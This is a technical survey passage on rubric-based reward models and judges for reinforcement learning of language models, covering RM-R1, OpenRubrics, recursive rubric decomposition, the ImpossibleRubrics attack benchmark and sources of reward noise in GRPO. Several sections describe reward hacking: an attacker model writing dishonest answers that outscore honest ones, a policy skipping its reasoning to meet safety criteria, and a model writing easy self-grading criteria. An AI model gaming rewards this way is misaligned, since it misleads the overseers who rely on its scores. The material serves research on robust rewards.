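The largest version built on Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.2 across three reward-model benchmarks, compared with 77.7 for GPT-4o and 78.8 for the best scalar reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.9, below the 77.5 of a scalar reward model of about the same size. Small models may benefit less from reasoning about criteria, but they are also the ones that need little enough compute to judge outputs throughout a training run.

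Chen and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time to the 32B model and tested each version on RewardBench:

| Version | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no further training | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and the chat/reasoning split | 90.8 |
| With rubrics, the split and distillation first (RM-R1) | 91.4 |

The paper's results don't fully support its conclusion that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient and that the other ingredients are indispensable. Reinforcement learning with no rubrics accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, and each of the other steps adds 0.6 or 0.7. The benchmark has about 3,000 items, so the sampling error of a single average is around 0.6 points, and the gain from any one of those steps could be due to chance.

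Distillation may matter more for stability. When the 14B model began reinforcement learning from a cold start (without distillation), training went well for most of the run, but the reward dropped sharply near the end. After distillation, the reward rose smoothly throughout. This is the most direct evidence here that warming up a judge before reinforcement learning makes its training more stable, but the comparison covers only one model size. The two runs also used different reward formulas, so distillation may not fully explain the difference.

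The paper also compares the rubrics that the two kinds of training produce. In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A only lists eleven symptoms, while response B explains the disease and describes seven.

| Criterion | Weight after a cold start | Weight in RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 40% | – |
| Accuracy | – | 40% |
| Comprehensiveness | 30% | 30% |
| Clarity and organization | 30% | 20% |
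| Helpfulness | – | 10% |
| **Verdict** | **A** | **B** |

The label favors B. RM-R1's rubric is clearly better for a medical question, and Chen and colleagues present its evaluation as a success. But the judge marks A down partly because it believes vision loss is not typical of sickle-cell disease, which is wrong, since retinal damage is a well-known complication. A reward of 1 for the correct verdict would reinforce this mistake along with the sound parts of the evaluation.

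### OpenRubrics and Rubric-RM

When one model both writes the criteria and applies them, researchers cannot tell from a wrong verdict whether the criteria or the judging was at fault. Using a separate model for each job lets them inspect, replace or train each one separately. Liu, Xu and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose in *OpenRubrics* and used it to train Rubric-RM, which consists of a rubric generator and a judge, each trained from its own copy of Qwen3-8B.

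The training rubrics come from contrastive rubric generation. A language model receives a prompt and two responses, one labeled preferred and the other rejected, and writes criteria that explain why one was preferred. It sorts the criteria into hard rules, which state the prompt's explicit requirements, and principles, which describe more general qualities of a good response.

One prompt in the paper is to rewrite the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" in the negative form. The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". Both arguably satisfy the hard rule, which is to rewrite the sentence in the negative, so that rule cannot separate them. One of the principles is to preserve the original meaning while negating it, and only the preferred response does so. A model that saw only the prompt might not have included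 that principle.

The next step is a preference-consistency filter. The same language model judges the two responses using the new rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict contradicts the known preference. Some prompts come with a ranked list of responses instead of a pair. For these, the model judges every pair on the list, and a rubric survives if

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly}}{\text{all pairs}} \geq 0.5$$

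The researchers then keep only the pairs that were ranked correctly using the rubric. Four ranked responses make six pairs, so a rubric that gets four pairs right stays in the dataset with those four, and a rubric that gets two right is removed entirely.

The filter removes rubrics that lead the judge to the wrong verdict, but a rubric can pass without helping the judge reach the right one. If one response is obviously better, the judge will choose it whatever the rubric contains. If the judge is guessing between two responses, it will be right half the time.

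Some of the known preferences come from reward models rather than people. For the science and medical prompts, the researchers generated responses with several open models and used two existing reward models to pick the best and worst. If those reward models favor length or formatting, contrastive generation will produce criteria that explain this preference, and the filter will accept them.

The finished dataset covers about 35,700 prompts, and training on it is purely supervised. The generator learns to reproduce each rubric from the prompt alone, and the judge learns to predict the label from the prompt, the two responses and the rubric. The generator's task is harder than that of the model that wrote the rubrics, because it has to anticipate what will separate good responses from bad ones without seeing any responses. But because its rubrics depend only on the prompt, a developer can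 generate one rubric per prompt, store it and apply it to every response, whereas DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write new criteria each time they judge.

Rubric-RM averaged 70.1 across ten test sets, compared with 61.7 for the best rival of similar size (a 7B version of RM-R1) and 57.7 for an untrained Qwen3-8B prompted to both write rubrics and judge with them. Taking a majority vote over five runs of the judge raised Rubric-RM's score to 73.0. Liu and colleagues credit the 12.4-point gain over the untrained model to their high-quality rubrics. But training changed the judge as well as the rubric generator, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the rubrics.

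A comparison using commercial models separates the two better because it uses the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, throughout. Adding rubrics written by GPT-4.1 mini raised the judge's average score from 64.9 to 71.3. Most of the gain came from tests of whether a response follows precise instructions, one of which rose from 13.2 to 42.5. But the rubrics lowered the judge's accuracy on ordinary chat from 89.6 to 79.6, and on health questions from 73.5 to 69.9. Rubrics seem to help most when the prompt contains explicit requirements that a judge might overlook. On other prompts, a mediocre rubric can distract the judge and make it less accurate.

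The researchers also used Rubric-RM to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through direct preference optimization. The policy's score on IFEval rose from 77.3 to 79.5, compared with 78.6 for the best competing method. Its score on HealthBench rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 when RM-R1-7B was the judge. These gains are modest, and they come from offline training, where the judge labels pairs of responses and the policy then learns from the labels. Liu and colleagues say the effect of such rewards in online reinforcement learning remains an open question, so their results do not show whether Rubric-RM would give GRPO a steady reward.

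### A policy that writes its own rubrics

The same model can also produce the work and the criteria for grading it. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model works through a problem and, given a different prompt, proposes rubrics for good reasoning. Its reward combines a score for how well the reasoning satisfies those rubrics with a second reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and −1 otherwise.

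This arrangement needs no separate grader, and the criteria can change as the policy improves. However, the model could write criteria that are easy to satisfy. Checking the final answer limits the harm here, because a wrong answer fails that check even if it meets the criteria, but an essay has no final answer to check.

### What supervised warm-up secures and what it leaves open

Supervised warm-up reliably teaches models the required output format. Without it, a judge may not name a winner, or a rubric generator may write an essay instead of a list, and the trainer can't use either output. Chen and colleagues added a reward for correct formatting to RM-R1's reinforcement learning stage and found that it made no significant difference, because the distilled model already formatted its output properly.

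Warm-up also gives the judge basic competence, some of which comes from data other than examples of judging. When DeepSeek left general instruction data out of the supervised stage, the judge's average score fell from 68.8 to 63.3, a larger drop than when it left out the filtered judgments.

During supervised warm-up, the model's loss depends on how much probability it gives to each token of the example rubric, not on whether its own rubric leads to the right verdict. The two sickle-cell rubrics show why this is a problem. Suppose a generator learned to copy RM-R1's rubric perfectly except that it wrote "relevance" where the original has "accuracy". Its loss would be low, but its rubric would omit the criterion that matters most in a medical answer. A generator that expressed all the right criteria in different words would have a much higher loss.

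DeepSeek and OpenRubrics filter the examples first, which improves what the model imitates but does not change how training scores the imitation. Xu and colleagues similarly criticize the warm-up stage of their own system, Rubric-ARM, because it trains the generator and the judge independently and optimizes neither directly for correct preferences. Rubric-RM's training ends after this stage, whereas Rubric-ARM then rewards both models for correct verdicts.

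Chen and colleagues argue mathematically for adding a reinforcement learning stage. Suppose a judge could follow either a robust rule, which always gives the right verdict, or a shortcut such as "choose the longer response". Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of supervised examples on which the two rules disagree, and $\delta$ the corresponding share in reinforcement learning. Switching from the shortcut to the robust rule reduces the supervised error by $\varepsilon$ and increases the rate of correct verdicts in reinforcement learning by $\delta$. They argue that $\varepsilon$ will usually be smaller than $\delta$, because filtering for good examples tends to remove the cases where the shortcut fails. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $\delta$ is 10%, the gain from abandoning the shortcut is ten times as large in reinforcement learning as in supervised training.

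The proof assumes that the labels always agree with the robust rule, but real labels may not. While preparing RM-R1's training data, the researchers found that in about 30% of one large preference dataset, the rejected responses consistently contained a particular formatting token and the preferred ones did not. They removed those pairs. Otherwise, a judge could have earned full reward on them by checking for the token, regardless of its rubric.

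## What makes a generated rubric good

A judge can reach the right verdict with a poor rubric, so a developer who wants to evaluate the rubric itself has to test several of its properties separately.

| Property | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | A program can split the rubric into criteria and weights. | Run the program and count the failures. |
| Coverage | Every requirement of the task has at least one criterion. | List the requirements without looking at the rubric, then count those that have a criterion. |
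| Discrimination | A judge using the rubric scores better responses above worse ones. | Score labeled pairs and count how often the better response gets the strictly higher score. |
| Fidelity | The criteria reward what the task requires, so a bad response cannot score well. | Write a bad response aimed at the rubric and see whether it beats a good one. |
| Non-redundancy | No two criteria reward the same thing. | Compare the criteria's meanings, or remove one and see whether accuracy falls. |
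| Checkability | The judge that will apply the rubric can decide each criterion correctly. | Compare its verdicts with those of experts or a program. |
| Consistency | Rubrics drawn repeatedly for one prompt lead to the same rewards. | Draw several rubrics and grade the same responses with each. |

### Passing one test and failing another

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes rubrics for a user's request for an email selling website speed services to online shop owners. The user wants the email to be as short as possible and to focus on the extra money the shops will make.

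Suppose response A does this in 40 words, while response B takes 300 and adds a case study and an account of the technology. A is clearly better. A also happens to have a question as its subject line, unlike B.

| Rubric | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The subject line is a question. | Discrimination: A scores above B. | Fidelity: the user did not ask for a question. |
| Mentions website speed; addresses shop owners; invites a reply. (The generator writes these three every time.) | Consistency | Coverage: nothing about length or money, so A and B tie. |
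| Is as short as it could possibly be. | Fidelity | Checkability: the judge does not know how short the email could be. |
| Has at most 100 words; is concise; has no padding; mentions extra revenue. | Coverage | Non-redundancy: length counts three times. |

The preference-consistency filter in OpenRubrics would accept the first rubric, because its verdict agrees with the label. If that rubric were used as a reward, the policy would learn to write subject lines as questions.

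### Measuring format, checkability and discrimination

Format failures are easy to miss. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected rubrics from eleven models. Of the first 45 from the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Flash, one was empty, two stopped partway and one was duplicated, yet the model's interface reported a normal finish for all four. A rubric that stops partway may still parse, and the format failure then becomes a coverage failure.

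Whether a judge can check a criterion depends on what the judge knows. Shen, Qiu and colleagues tell their generator to name Ottawa in the criterion instead of writing "Mentions the capital city of Canada", so that the judge doesn't need to supply the answer. Developers can also replace the judge with a program where the task allows it. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) do this in *RUBAS* to train agents (language models that use tools such as web search) to act safely. A judge model decides only whether the agent refused a request, and programs check every other kind of criterion, such as whether the agent called a required tool.

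Criteria that a program checks can still lack fidelity. Loye and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the reasoning blank, because the policy could otherwise meet the safety criteria by skipping its reasoning.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, split discrimination into two numbers. The first is how often a criterion, used alone, favors one response instead of producing a tie. (They call this "coverage", though it differs from coverage in the table above.) The second, precision, is how often the criterion is right when it does favor one. Multiplying them gives its accuracy over all pairs:

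$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of pairs decided} \times \text{precision}$$

The criterion on clarity and structure decided 97.9% of held-out pairs and was right on 65.1% of those, so its accuracy across all pairs was 64%. The criterion on fidelity to narrative and context was right slightly more often when it decided, at 68.2%, but it decided only 71.9% of pairs, so its accuracy was 49%. Removing the first criterion from the full set lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, and removing the second lowered it by 3.7, so neither was redundant.

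### Recursive rubric decomposition

A bad rubric can be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions in areas such as reasoning, math and coding. GPT-4o chose the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 41.5%.

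Both results with rubrics are below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties may explain part of this. The judge prefers a response only if its total score is strictly higher, and two responses that meet a list of vague criteria get the same total.

The researchers' solution is recursive rubric decomposition (RRD):

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then writes an initial rubric.
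2. A judge checks each criterion against the eight samples. If more than two samples meet it, the generator proposes two narrower criteria.
3. One filter discards any criterion that favors a response from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over one from a stronger model (GPT-4o).
4. Another filter discards criteria that contradict an existing one or share at least 70% of its meaning. A language model makes this decision.
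5. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. A formula then assigns the weights.

Splitting criteria is meant to help a rubric distinguish between responses. A criterion that every response meets has no effect on the advantages in GRPO. On JudgeBench, the rubrics grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20 within three rounds.

The case for adding criteria rests on a bound on the judge's error. Suppose $m$ criteria with equal weights each vote +1 or −1 on which of two responses is better. Let $\mu$ be each criterion's edge, meaning the average of its votes when +1 is the right answer, so that a criterion no better than guessing has an edge of 0. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of its errors and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. Then

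$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \leq \exp\left(-\frac{m\mu^2}{2\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

For criteria that are right 65% of the time, $\mu = 0.3$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and independent errors, going from 10 criteria to 30 lowers the bound from 0.64 to 0.26. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the same increase lowers it only from 0.89 to 0.87.

The bound assumes that every criterion has a positive edge. Its "errors" include systematic mistakes as well as random ones. In the email task, criteria that reward statistics, case studies and metaphors all favor longer emails, so they tend to be wrong together, and adding more such criteria would not cancel the mistake.

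The weighting step tries to correct for such overlap. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores, which the researchers can estimate from unlabeled responses, the weights are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Suppose there are three criteria with equal variance, and the first two have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is independent. Their weights are then in the ratio 0.75 : 0.75 : 1. The overlapping pair counts for 1.49 times as much as the third criterion, instead of twice as much. Even as the correlation approaches 1, the pair still counts for about 1.41 times as much, so the formula reduces double counting without removing it. It also ignores importance. Nothing in the covariance matrix shows that the user cares more about a short email than about a good metaphor.

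### Where decomposition goes wrong

RRD's own rubric for the sales email illustrates the problem. The initial rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final one has thirty and no word limit. One vague criterion is about concise language, but nearly all the others reward adding something, such as an analogy, a case study, industry statistics or a description of the technology, so an email that met all thirty could not be short. Two of the criteria reward mentioning search engine rankings, an obvious overlap that the redundancy filter missed.

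The filter that compares a weak model with a strong one is unlikely to catch this, because the stronger model's email may well be longer. Shen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer brevity, caution or a refusal, and recommend disabling or replacing it in those domains.

In another example, the user says that there are 10 apples today and that one was eaten yesterday, then asks how many are left. The initial criteria all concern the correct answer and its explanation. RRD added two that reward imaginative storytelling. If most sample responses already give the right answer, they differ little in substance, and a generator told to find differences may pick irrelevant ones. The researchers call this risk over-decomposition and rely on the redundancy filter and the stopping rule to contain it.

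### RRD as a judge and as a training reward

RRD nevertheless improved both judges on JudgeBench and on PPE, a set of about 10,200 human preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
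| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, covariance weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Showing the generator sample responses recovered most of the loss, but the resulting rubrics still did worse than no rubric in three of the four columns. Splitting and filtering raised all four above the no-rubric baseline, and the covariance weights added another 2.5 to 3.7 points.

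Much of GPT-4o's 17.7-point gain on JudgeBench depended on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote half of the sample responses. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples itself, RRD reached only 62.3, a gain of 6.7 points. Some of the benefit may come from knowledge that passed from Gemini's responses into the rubric. The generator's instructions forbid criteria that answer the question, but on one law question with ten options, a final criterion closely matches the reasoning in one of the options. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics may likewise contain knowledge from the reference answers used to write them.

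For the training test, GPT-4o wrote rubrics for 4,000 prompts from real conversations, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B judged the responses. Training used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. For Qwen3-4B, the reward rose by 150–160% with RRD and by 10–20% with simpler rubrics. Each run measured its reward with its own rubrics, so these percentages are not a fair comparison. RRD looks for criteria that few responses meet, so its rewards probably started lower and had more room to rise.

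The benchmark scores are more informative:

| Reward used in training | Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B, BiGGen Bench | Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Rubrics from prompt and samples | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
| RRD, covariance weights | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

RRD did best for both policies, but it led by 2 to 4 points, not by the large factor one would expect from the reward curves. The benchmarks also use rubrics for grading, as does Gunjal and colleagues' medical test.

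### ImpossibleRubrics

JudgeBench and PPE test whether a rubric helps a judge rank two existing responses. A policy in training can produce new ones, so a rubric also has to withstand responses that exploit it, which ImpossibleRubrics tests directly.

The benchmark has 169 tasks in which the evidence cannot support the answer the user demands. For example, the question may rest on a false premise, or the sources may conflict. Each task comes with a closed set of documents and a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and must not claim. Another 48 answerable tasks serve as controls.

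In one task, the user demands a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model awards 20 of its 100 points for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial exists. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents support no estimate scored 36.

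The test has four steps:

1. The generator reads the question and documents and writes a rubric. Its instructions do not mention that the task may be unanswerable.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to get the highest score it can, regardless of honesty.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and a prepared honest answer.
4. Opus 5, now in the role of "oracle", checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

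If $J(a; r)$ is the judge's score for answer $a$ under rubric $r$, $a^*$ is the attacker's answer and $a_0$ the honest one, the attack succeeds when

$$J(a^*; r) \geq J(a_0; r) \quad \text{and } a^* \text{ violates the certificate}$$

On 150 of the tasks, the attack succeeded against 8% of the rubrics from Opus 5, the most robust generator, and 26% of those from GPT-5.4-mini, the least robust. Qin and colleagues selected another set of 45 hard tasks on which the attack had succeeded against at least two of three reference generators. On these tasks, the success rates ranged from 36% to 98%.

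For comparison, Qin and colleagues tested two kinds of rubric that no generator had written. Rubrics copied from the certificates withstood all 45 attacks. A generic rubric that asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalized hedging failed on 64% of the tasks, and seven of the eleven generators did no better. They suggest that specific criteria can give the attacker a list of false claims to make. Specific criteria are usually easier to check, so checkability and fidelity may sometimes conflict.

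Telling the generator to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. The attack's success rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5.

These percentages depend heavily on the oracle. For one set of 45 attacks, the researchers kept the judge's scores fixed and had three models each check the answers against the certificates. The attack success rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The researchers do not establish which model was most accurate.

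The attacker is also much more hostile than an ordinary policy. In a smaller test on 18 hard tasks, a model wrote five answers to each task without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the one with the highest score. The judge picked an honest answer on all 13 tasks that had one. The other five had none, so 27.8% of its choices were dishonest overall, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. A rubric that fails under attack can still be useful for choosing among ordinary responses, although long training may make the policy behave more like the attacker.

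### Redrawing the rubric

Most of these rates come from one rubric per task. To see how much the rates depend on which rubric a generator happens to write, Qin and colleagues had three generators write new rubrics for the 45 hard tasks and reran the attack on each.

| Generator | Rubrics per task | Success rate, original draw | Success rate, redrawn rubrics | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
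| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 71% | 63.3% | 27 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 96% | 81.5% | 7 of 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 98% | 82.2% | 12 of 45 |

On 27 of the 45 tasks, the attack succeeded against some of Opus 4.8's rubrics and failed against others. This does not mean Opus 4.8 is less consistent than the other two models, because it had six rubrics per task and they had three, which gives 15 pairs that could disagree instead of 3. Sonnet's and Haiku's rubrics also failed so often that mixed results were less likely.

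Some of the variation comes from the attacker, which writes a new answer each time, and from the judge and the oracle, whose decisions can vary. When the researchers repeated the test under identical conditions, the result changed on 3 of 22 tasks, or 13.6%. If that rate applied to the 45 hard tasks and each run were independent, six runs with a fixed rubric would give mixed results on at most 37% of them, or about 17 tasks. The actual number was 27, which suggests that the rubrics themselves made a difference, but 22 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

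A further test with GPT-5.6-sol shows that an average can hide changes on individual tasks. The test used three rubrics for each of 20 tasks. The attack succeeded 7, 7 and 6 times, but the result changed on three of the tasks.

### Why other studies find stable rubrics

Xie and colleagues report much less variation. In their method, which other papers call Auto-Rubric, a language model writes criteria for each pair of responses and revises them until a judge using them picks the preferred response. The method then selects criteria that differ in meaning and groups them into five general dimensions, such as factual accuracy and clarity. It needs only 70 pairs, and the judge uses the same rubric for every prompt.

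The researchers ran the whole process five times on different samples of pairs and got five different rubrics. They then measured the accuracy of two judges on four benchmarks with each rubric. The standard deviation in accuracy across the five rubrics was between 0.18 and 0.38 percentage points. On RewardBench 2, the rubrics raised the larger judge's accuracy from 75.6% to 82.2%, a gain far larger than the variation between rubrics.

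This shows that average accuracy is stable, but the five rubrics may still lead to different verdicts. Two rubrics that are each right on 82% of pairs could disagree on up to 36% of them if their mistakes fall on different pairs. A developer choosing a judge may care mostly about the average, but in GRPO the policy's update on a prompt depends on the rewards for that prompt's responses, so these disagreements could change the update.

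Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether the reward model in *RubricRM* writes similar rubrics when given the same instruction repeatedly. The model compares generated or edited images and writes a new rubric for each instruction. They sampled five rubrics per instruction, matched the dimensions by meaning and calculated their similarity.

| Rubrics compared | Image generation | Image editing |
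|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Different instruction, same type | 0.597 | 0.651 |
| Different type of instruction | 0.563 | 0.612 |

Rubrics for the same instruction are clearly more alike than rubrics for different ones. But even rubrics for unrelated instructions score around 0.6 on this scale, so rubrics regenerated for the same instruction are only about halfway from that level to being identical. The weights of matched dimensions differed by an average of 0.10 for generation and 0.11 for editing, which Kan and colleagues describe as small. The rubrics in their training data average three to four dimensions, so a typical weight is about 0.3 and the difference is roughly a third of that weight.

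The analysis did not score any images with the redrawn rubrics, so it does not show how much the rewards would vary. Rubrics with similar wording can produce different rewards. For example, changing a limit from 100 words to 50 could reverse the ranking of two emails. Two differently worded rubrics can also rank every response the same way. When Kan and colleagues trained the reward model with GRPO, they used the same rubric for every judgment of an item, because scores under different dimensions would not be comparable and would add substantial noise.

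The three studies measured text similarity, the judge's average accuracy and the outcome of an attack on a single task. A direct test for GRPO would sample several rubrics for the same prompt, grade the same ordinary responses with each one and compare the resulting advantages. ImpossibleRubrics comes closest to this, but its attacks are extreme and its 45 tasks were designed to be hard.

### Which properties affect noise and which affect bias

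Poor coverage and poor fidelity cause bias. If a rubric for the sales email omits length, grading the email a hundred times with that rubric repeats the same error. Redundancy also causes bias by giving one requirement too much weight, and it limits the benefit of adding criteria because the errors of overlapping criteria do not cancel.

Weak discrimination makes the reward more vulnerable to noise. If a rubric barely separates good responses from bad ones, small fluctuations in the judge's verdicts can decide the ranking, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those fluctuations into full-sized advantages. Poor checkability can cause noise or bias. With a vague criterion such as "engaging", the judge may change its verdict from one grading to the next, which adds noise, or consistently favor long responses, which adds bias. An invalid format may leave the trainer with no reward, or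 with the same default reward for every response, which leads to advantage collapse.

The effect of inconsistent rubrics depends on whether the developer regenerates or reuses them. Suppose a generator omits the length requirement from half of its rubrics for the email. If the developer generates a new rubric each time the prompt comes up, the reward varies between rubrics and, on average, gives length half the intended weight. If the developer stores one rubric and reuses it, the variation disappears, but there is a 50% chance that the reward for that prompt ignores length throughout training.

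Making the generator more consistent would reduce the noise but not necessarily the bias. The generic rubric in ImpossibleRubrics had the same wording for every task, and the attack still succeeded on 64% of them.

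## Where the noise in a rubric reward comes from

The same response can get different rewards because the judge applies the rubric differently, the generator writes a new rubric, or a developer has retrained one of the models between gradings. Each cause has a different remedy. Other faults affect the reward the same way every time, so regrading cannot reveal them.

### Noise, bias, drift and advantage collapse

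The table applies these four terms to the sales email that the user wanted as short as possible.

| Problem | Example | Effect of averaging many gradings |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The judge reads one rubric three times and gives the same email 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. | Removes it |
| Bias | The rubric omits length, so a 300-word email always beats a 40-word one. | Leaves it unchanged |
| Drift | The email scores 0.7 early in training and 0.5 after an update to the judge. | Leaves the gap between versions |
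| Advantage collapse | All eight emails in the group score 0.7. | Helps only if rounding hid a real difference |

Drift in the generator and judge does less harm in GRPO than you might expect from the changing scores, as long as the same version of both scores the whole group, because a uniform change in strictness cancels out. An update matters when it changes which email scores highest. Drift also makes training curves hard to read, because a falling average reward could mean a worse policy or a stricter judge.

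Advantage collapse can occur even when the reward has no errors. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Tutor* that when a prompt is much too easy or too hard, the responses have no differences for even an excellent judge to detect.

### Splitting the variance of one response's reward

Suppose a developer keeps the prompt and response fixed, has the generator write a new rubric $b$, and has the judge score the response with it. The variance of the reward $R$ then has two parts:

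$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid b)]}_{\text{judge's reading of one rubric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_b(\mathbb{E}[R \mid b])}_{\text{differences between rubrics}}$$

For example, suppose the generator writes one of two rubrics with equal probability. The judge scores the response 0.9 or 0.7 under the first rubric and 0.5 or 0.3 under the second, again with equal probability. The judge contributes 0.01 to the variance. The rubrics' average scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so the choice of rubric contributes 0.04, and the total variance is 0.05.

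Averaging four verdicts on one rubric reduces the total variance only to 0.0425, because it doesn't reduce the variance between rubrics, which is the larger part. Drawing four rubrics and averaging one verdict on each reduces the total to 0.0125 with the same number of verdicts. If the judge were the main source of variation, using four rubrics would be little better than taking four verdicts on one.

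Both parts of the variance can be large before the models are trained. If a judge marks a criterion as met with probability $p$, its variance on that criterion is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when it is guessing and 0.09 when it gives the same answer 90% of the time. An untrained generator may include the length limit in some rubrics and omit it from others. Training the generator to write clearer criteria can also reduce the judge's part.

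In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of judge affects training. They compared five judge models with human experts on 940 criteria, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They then used each judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts with their method, RuscaRL, which shows the policy some of the criteria while it writes and gradually withdraws them. The table gives four of the results on a 500-question HealthBench subset, where the untrained policy scored 23.4.

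| Judge used in training | Kappa | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 48.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 |

The weakest judge was the same model as the untrained policy, yet training on its verdicts nearly doubled the policy's score. A judge can therefore be useful without being very reliable, at least when physicians wrote the rubrics. The judges' agreement with experts was measured by kappa, which does not distinguish random mistakes from consistent ones. Kappa is also an imperfect guide to training results, since two judges that each had a kappa of 0.74 produced policies 7.7 points apart.

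### Which differences between rubrics reach the policy

GRPO removes some of the variation between rubrics if the whole group shares one rubric. The score of response $i$ under rubric $b$ is

$$s_i(b) = q_i + h(b) + d_i(b) + e_i$$

Here $q_i$ is response $i$'s average score across all the rubrics the generator might write. $h(b)$ is the rubric's leniency towards the whole group, $d_i(b)$ is any extra credit or penalty it gives response $i$ in particular, and $e_i$ is the judge's noise. When all responses in the group share a rubric, $h(b)$ is the same in every score, so subtracting the group mean removes it.

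If each response gets its own rubric, differences in leniency can change the ranking. Suppose rubric X gives responses A and B scores of 0.8 and 0.6, while rubric Y gives them 0.4 and 0.2. Both put A ahead by 0.2. If the generator draws a rubric separately for each response, there are four equally likely outcomes:

| Rubric for A | Rubric for B | A's score | B's score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
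| X | X | 0.8 | 0.6 | A |
| X | Y | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |
| Y | X | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Y | Y | 0.4 | 0.2 | A |

When the two responses are scored with separately drawn rubrics, their order reverses in a quarter of draws, even though both rubrics rank them correctly. In a group of two, GRPO gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap between their scores. The average advantage of A, the better response, therefore falls from +1 with a shared rubric to +0.5 with separate ones. DeepSeek-GRM could have this problem if it scored each response in a separate call, because it generates new principles every time.

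Sharing a rubric does not remove $d_i(b)$. For example, long emails still gain an advantage when the shared rubric omits length. Qin and colleagues redrew rubrics for hard tasks and found that these differences can be substantial.

### How normalization magnifies small differences

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these two groups of four responses get identical advantages:

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
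|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.014 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.283 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 |

If the judge's scores typically vary by 0.02 from one grading to the next, the differences in the first group may be pure noise, while those in the second are almost certainly real. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation, would make the first group's advantages one-twentieth the size of the second's.

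A near-tie can do more harm than an exact tie, because rewards that differ only by noise push the policy in a random direction at full strength. Near-ties may become more common as training succeeds, because the policy's responses to a prompt grow more alike while the judge's noise stays the same.

### How often one judge contradicts itself

In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) directly measured the variance that comes from the judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The judge used the same ten general standards for every prompt, so none of the variation came from differences between rubrics.

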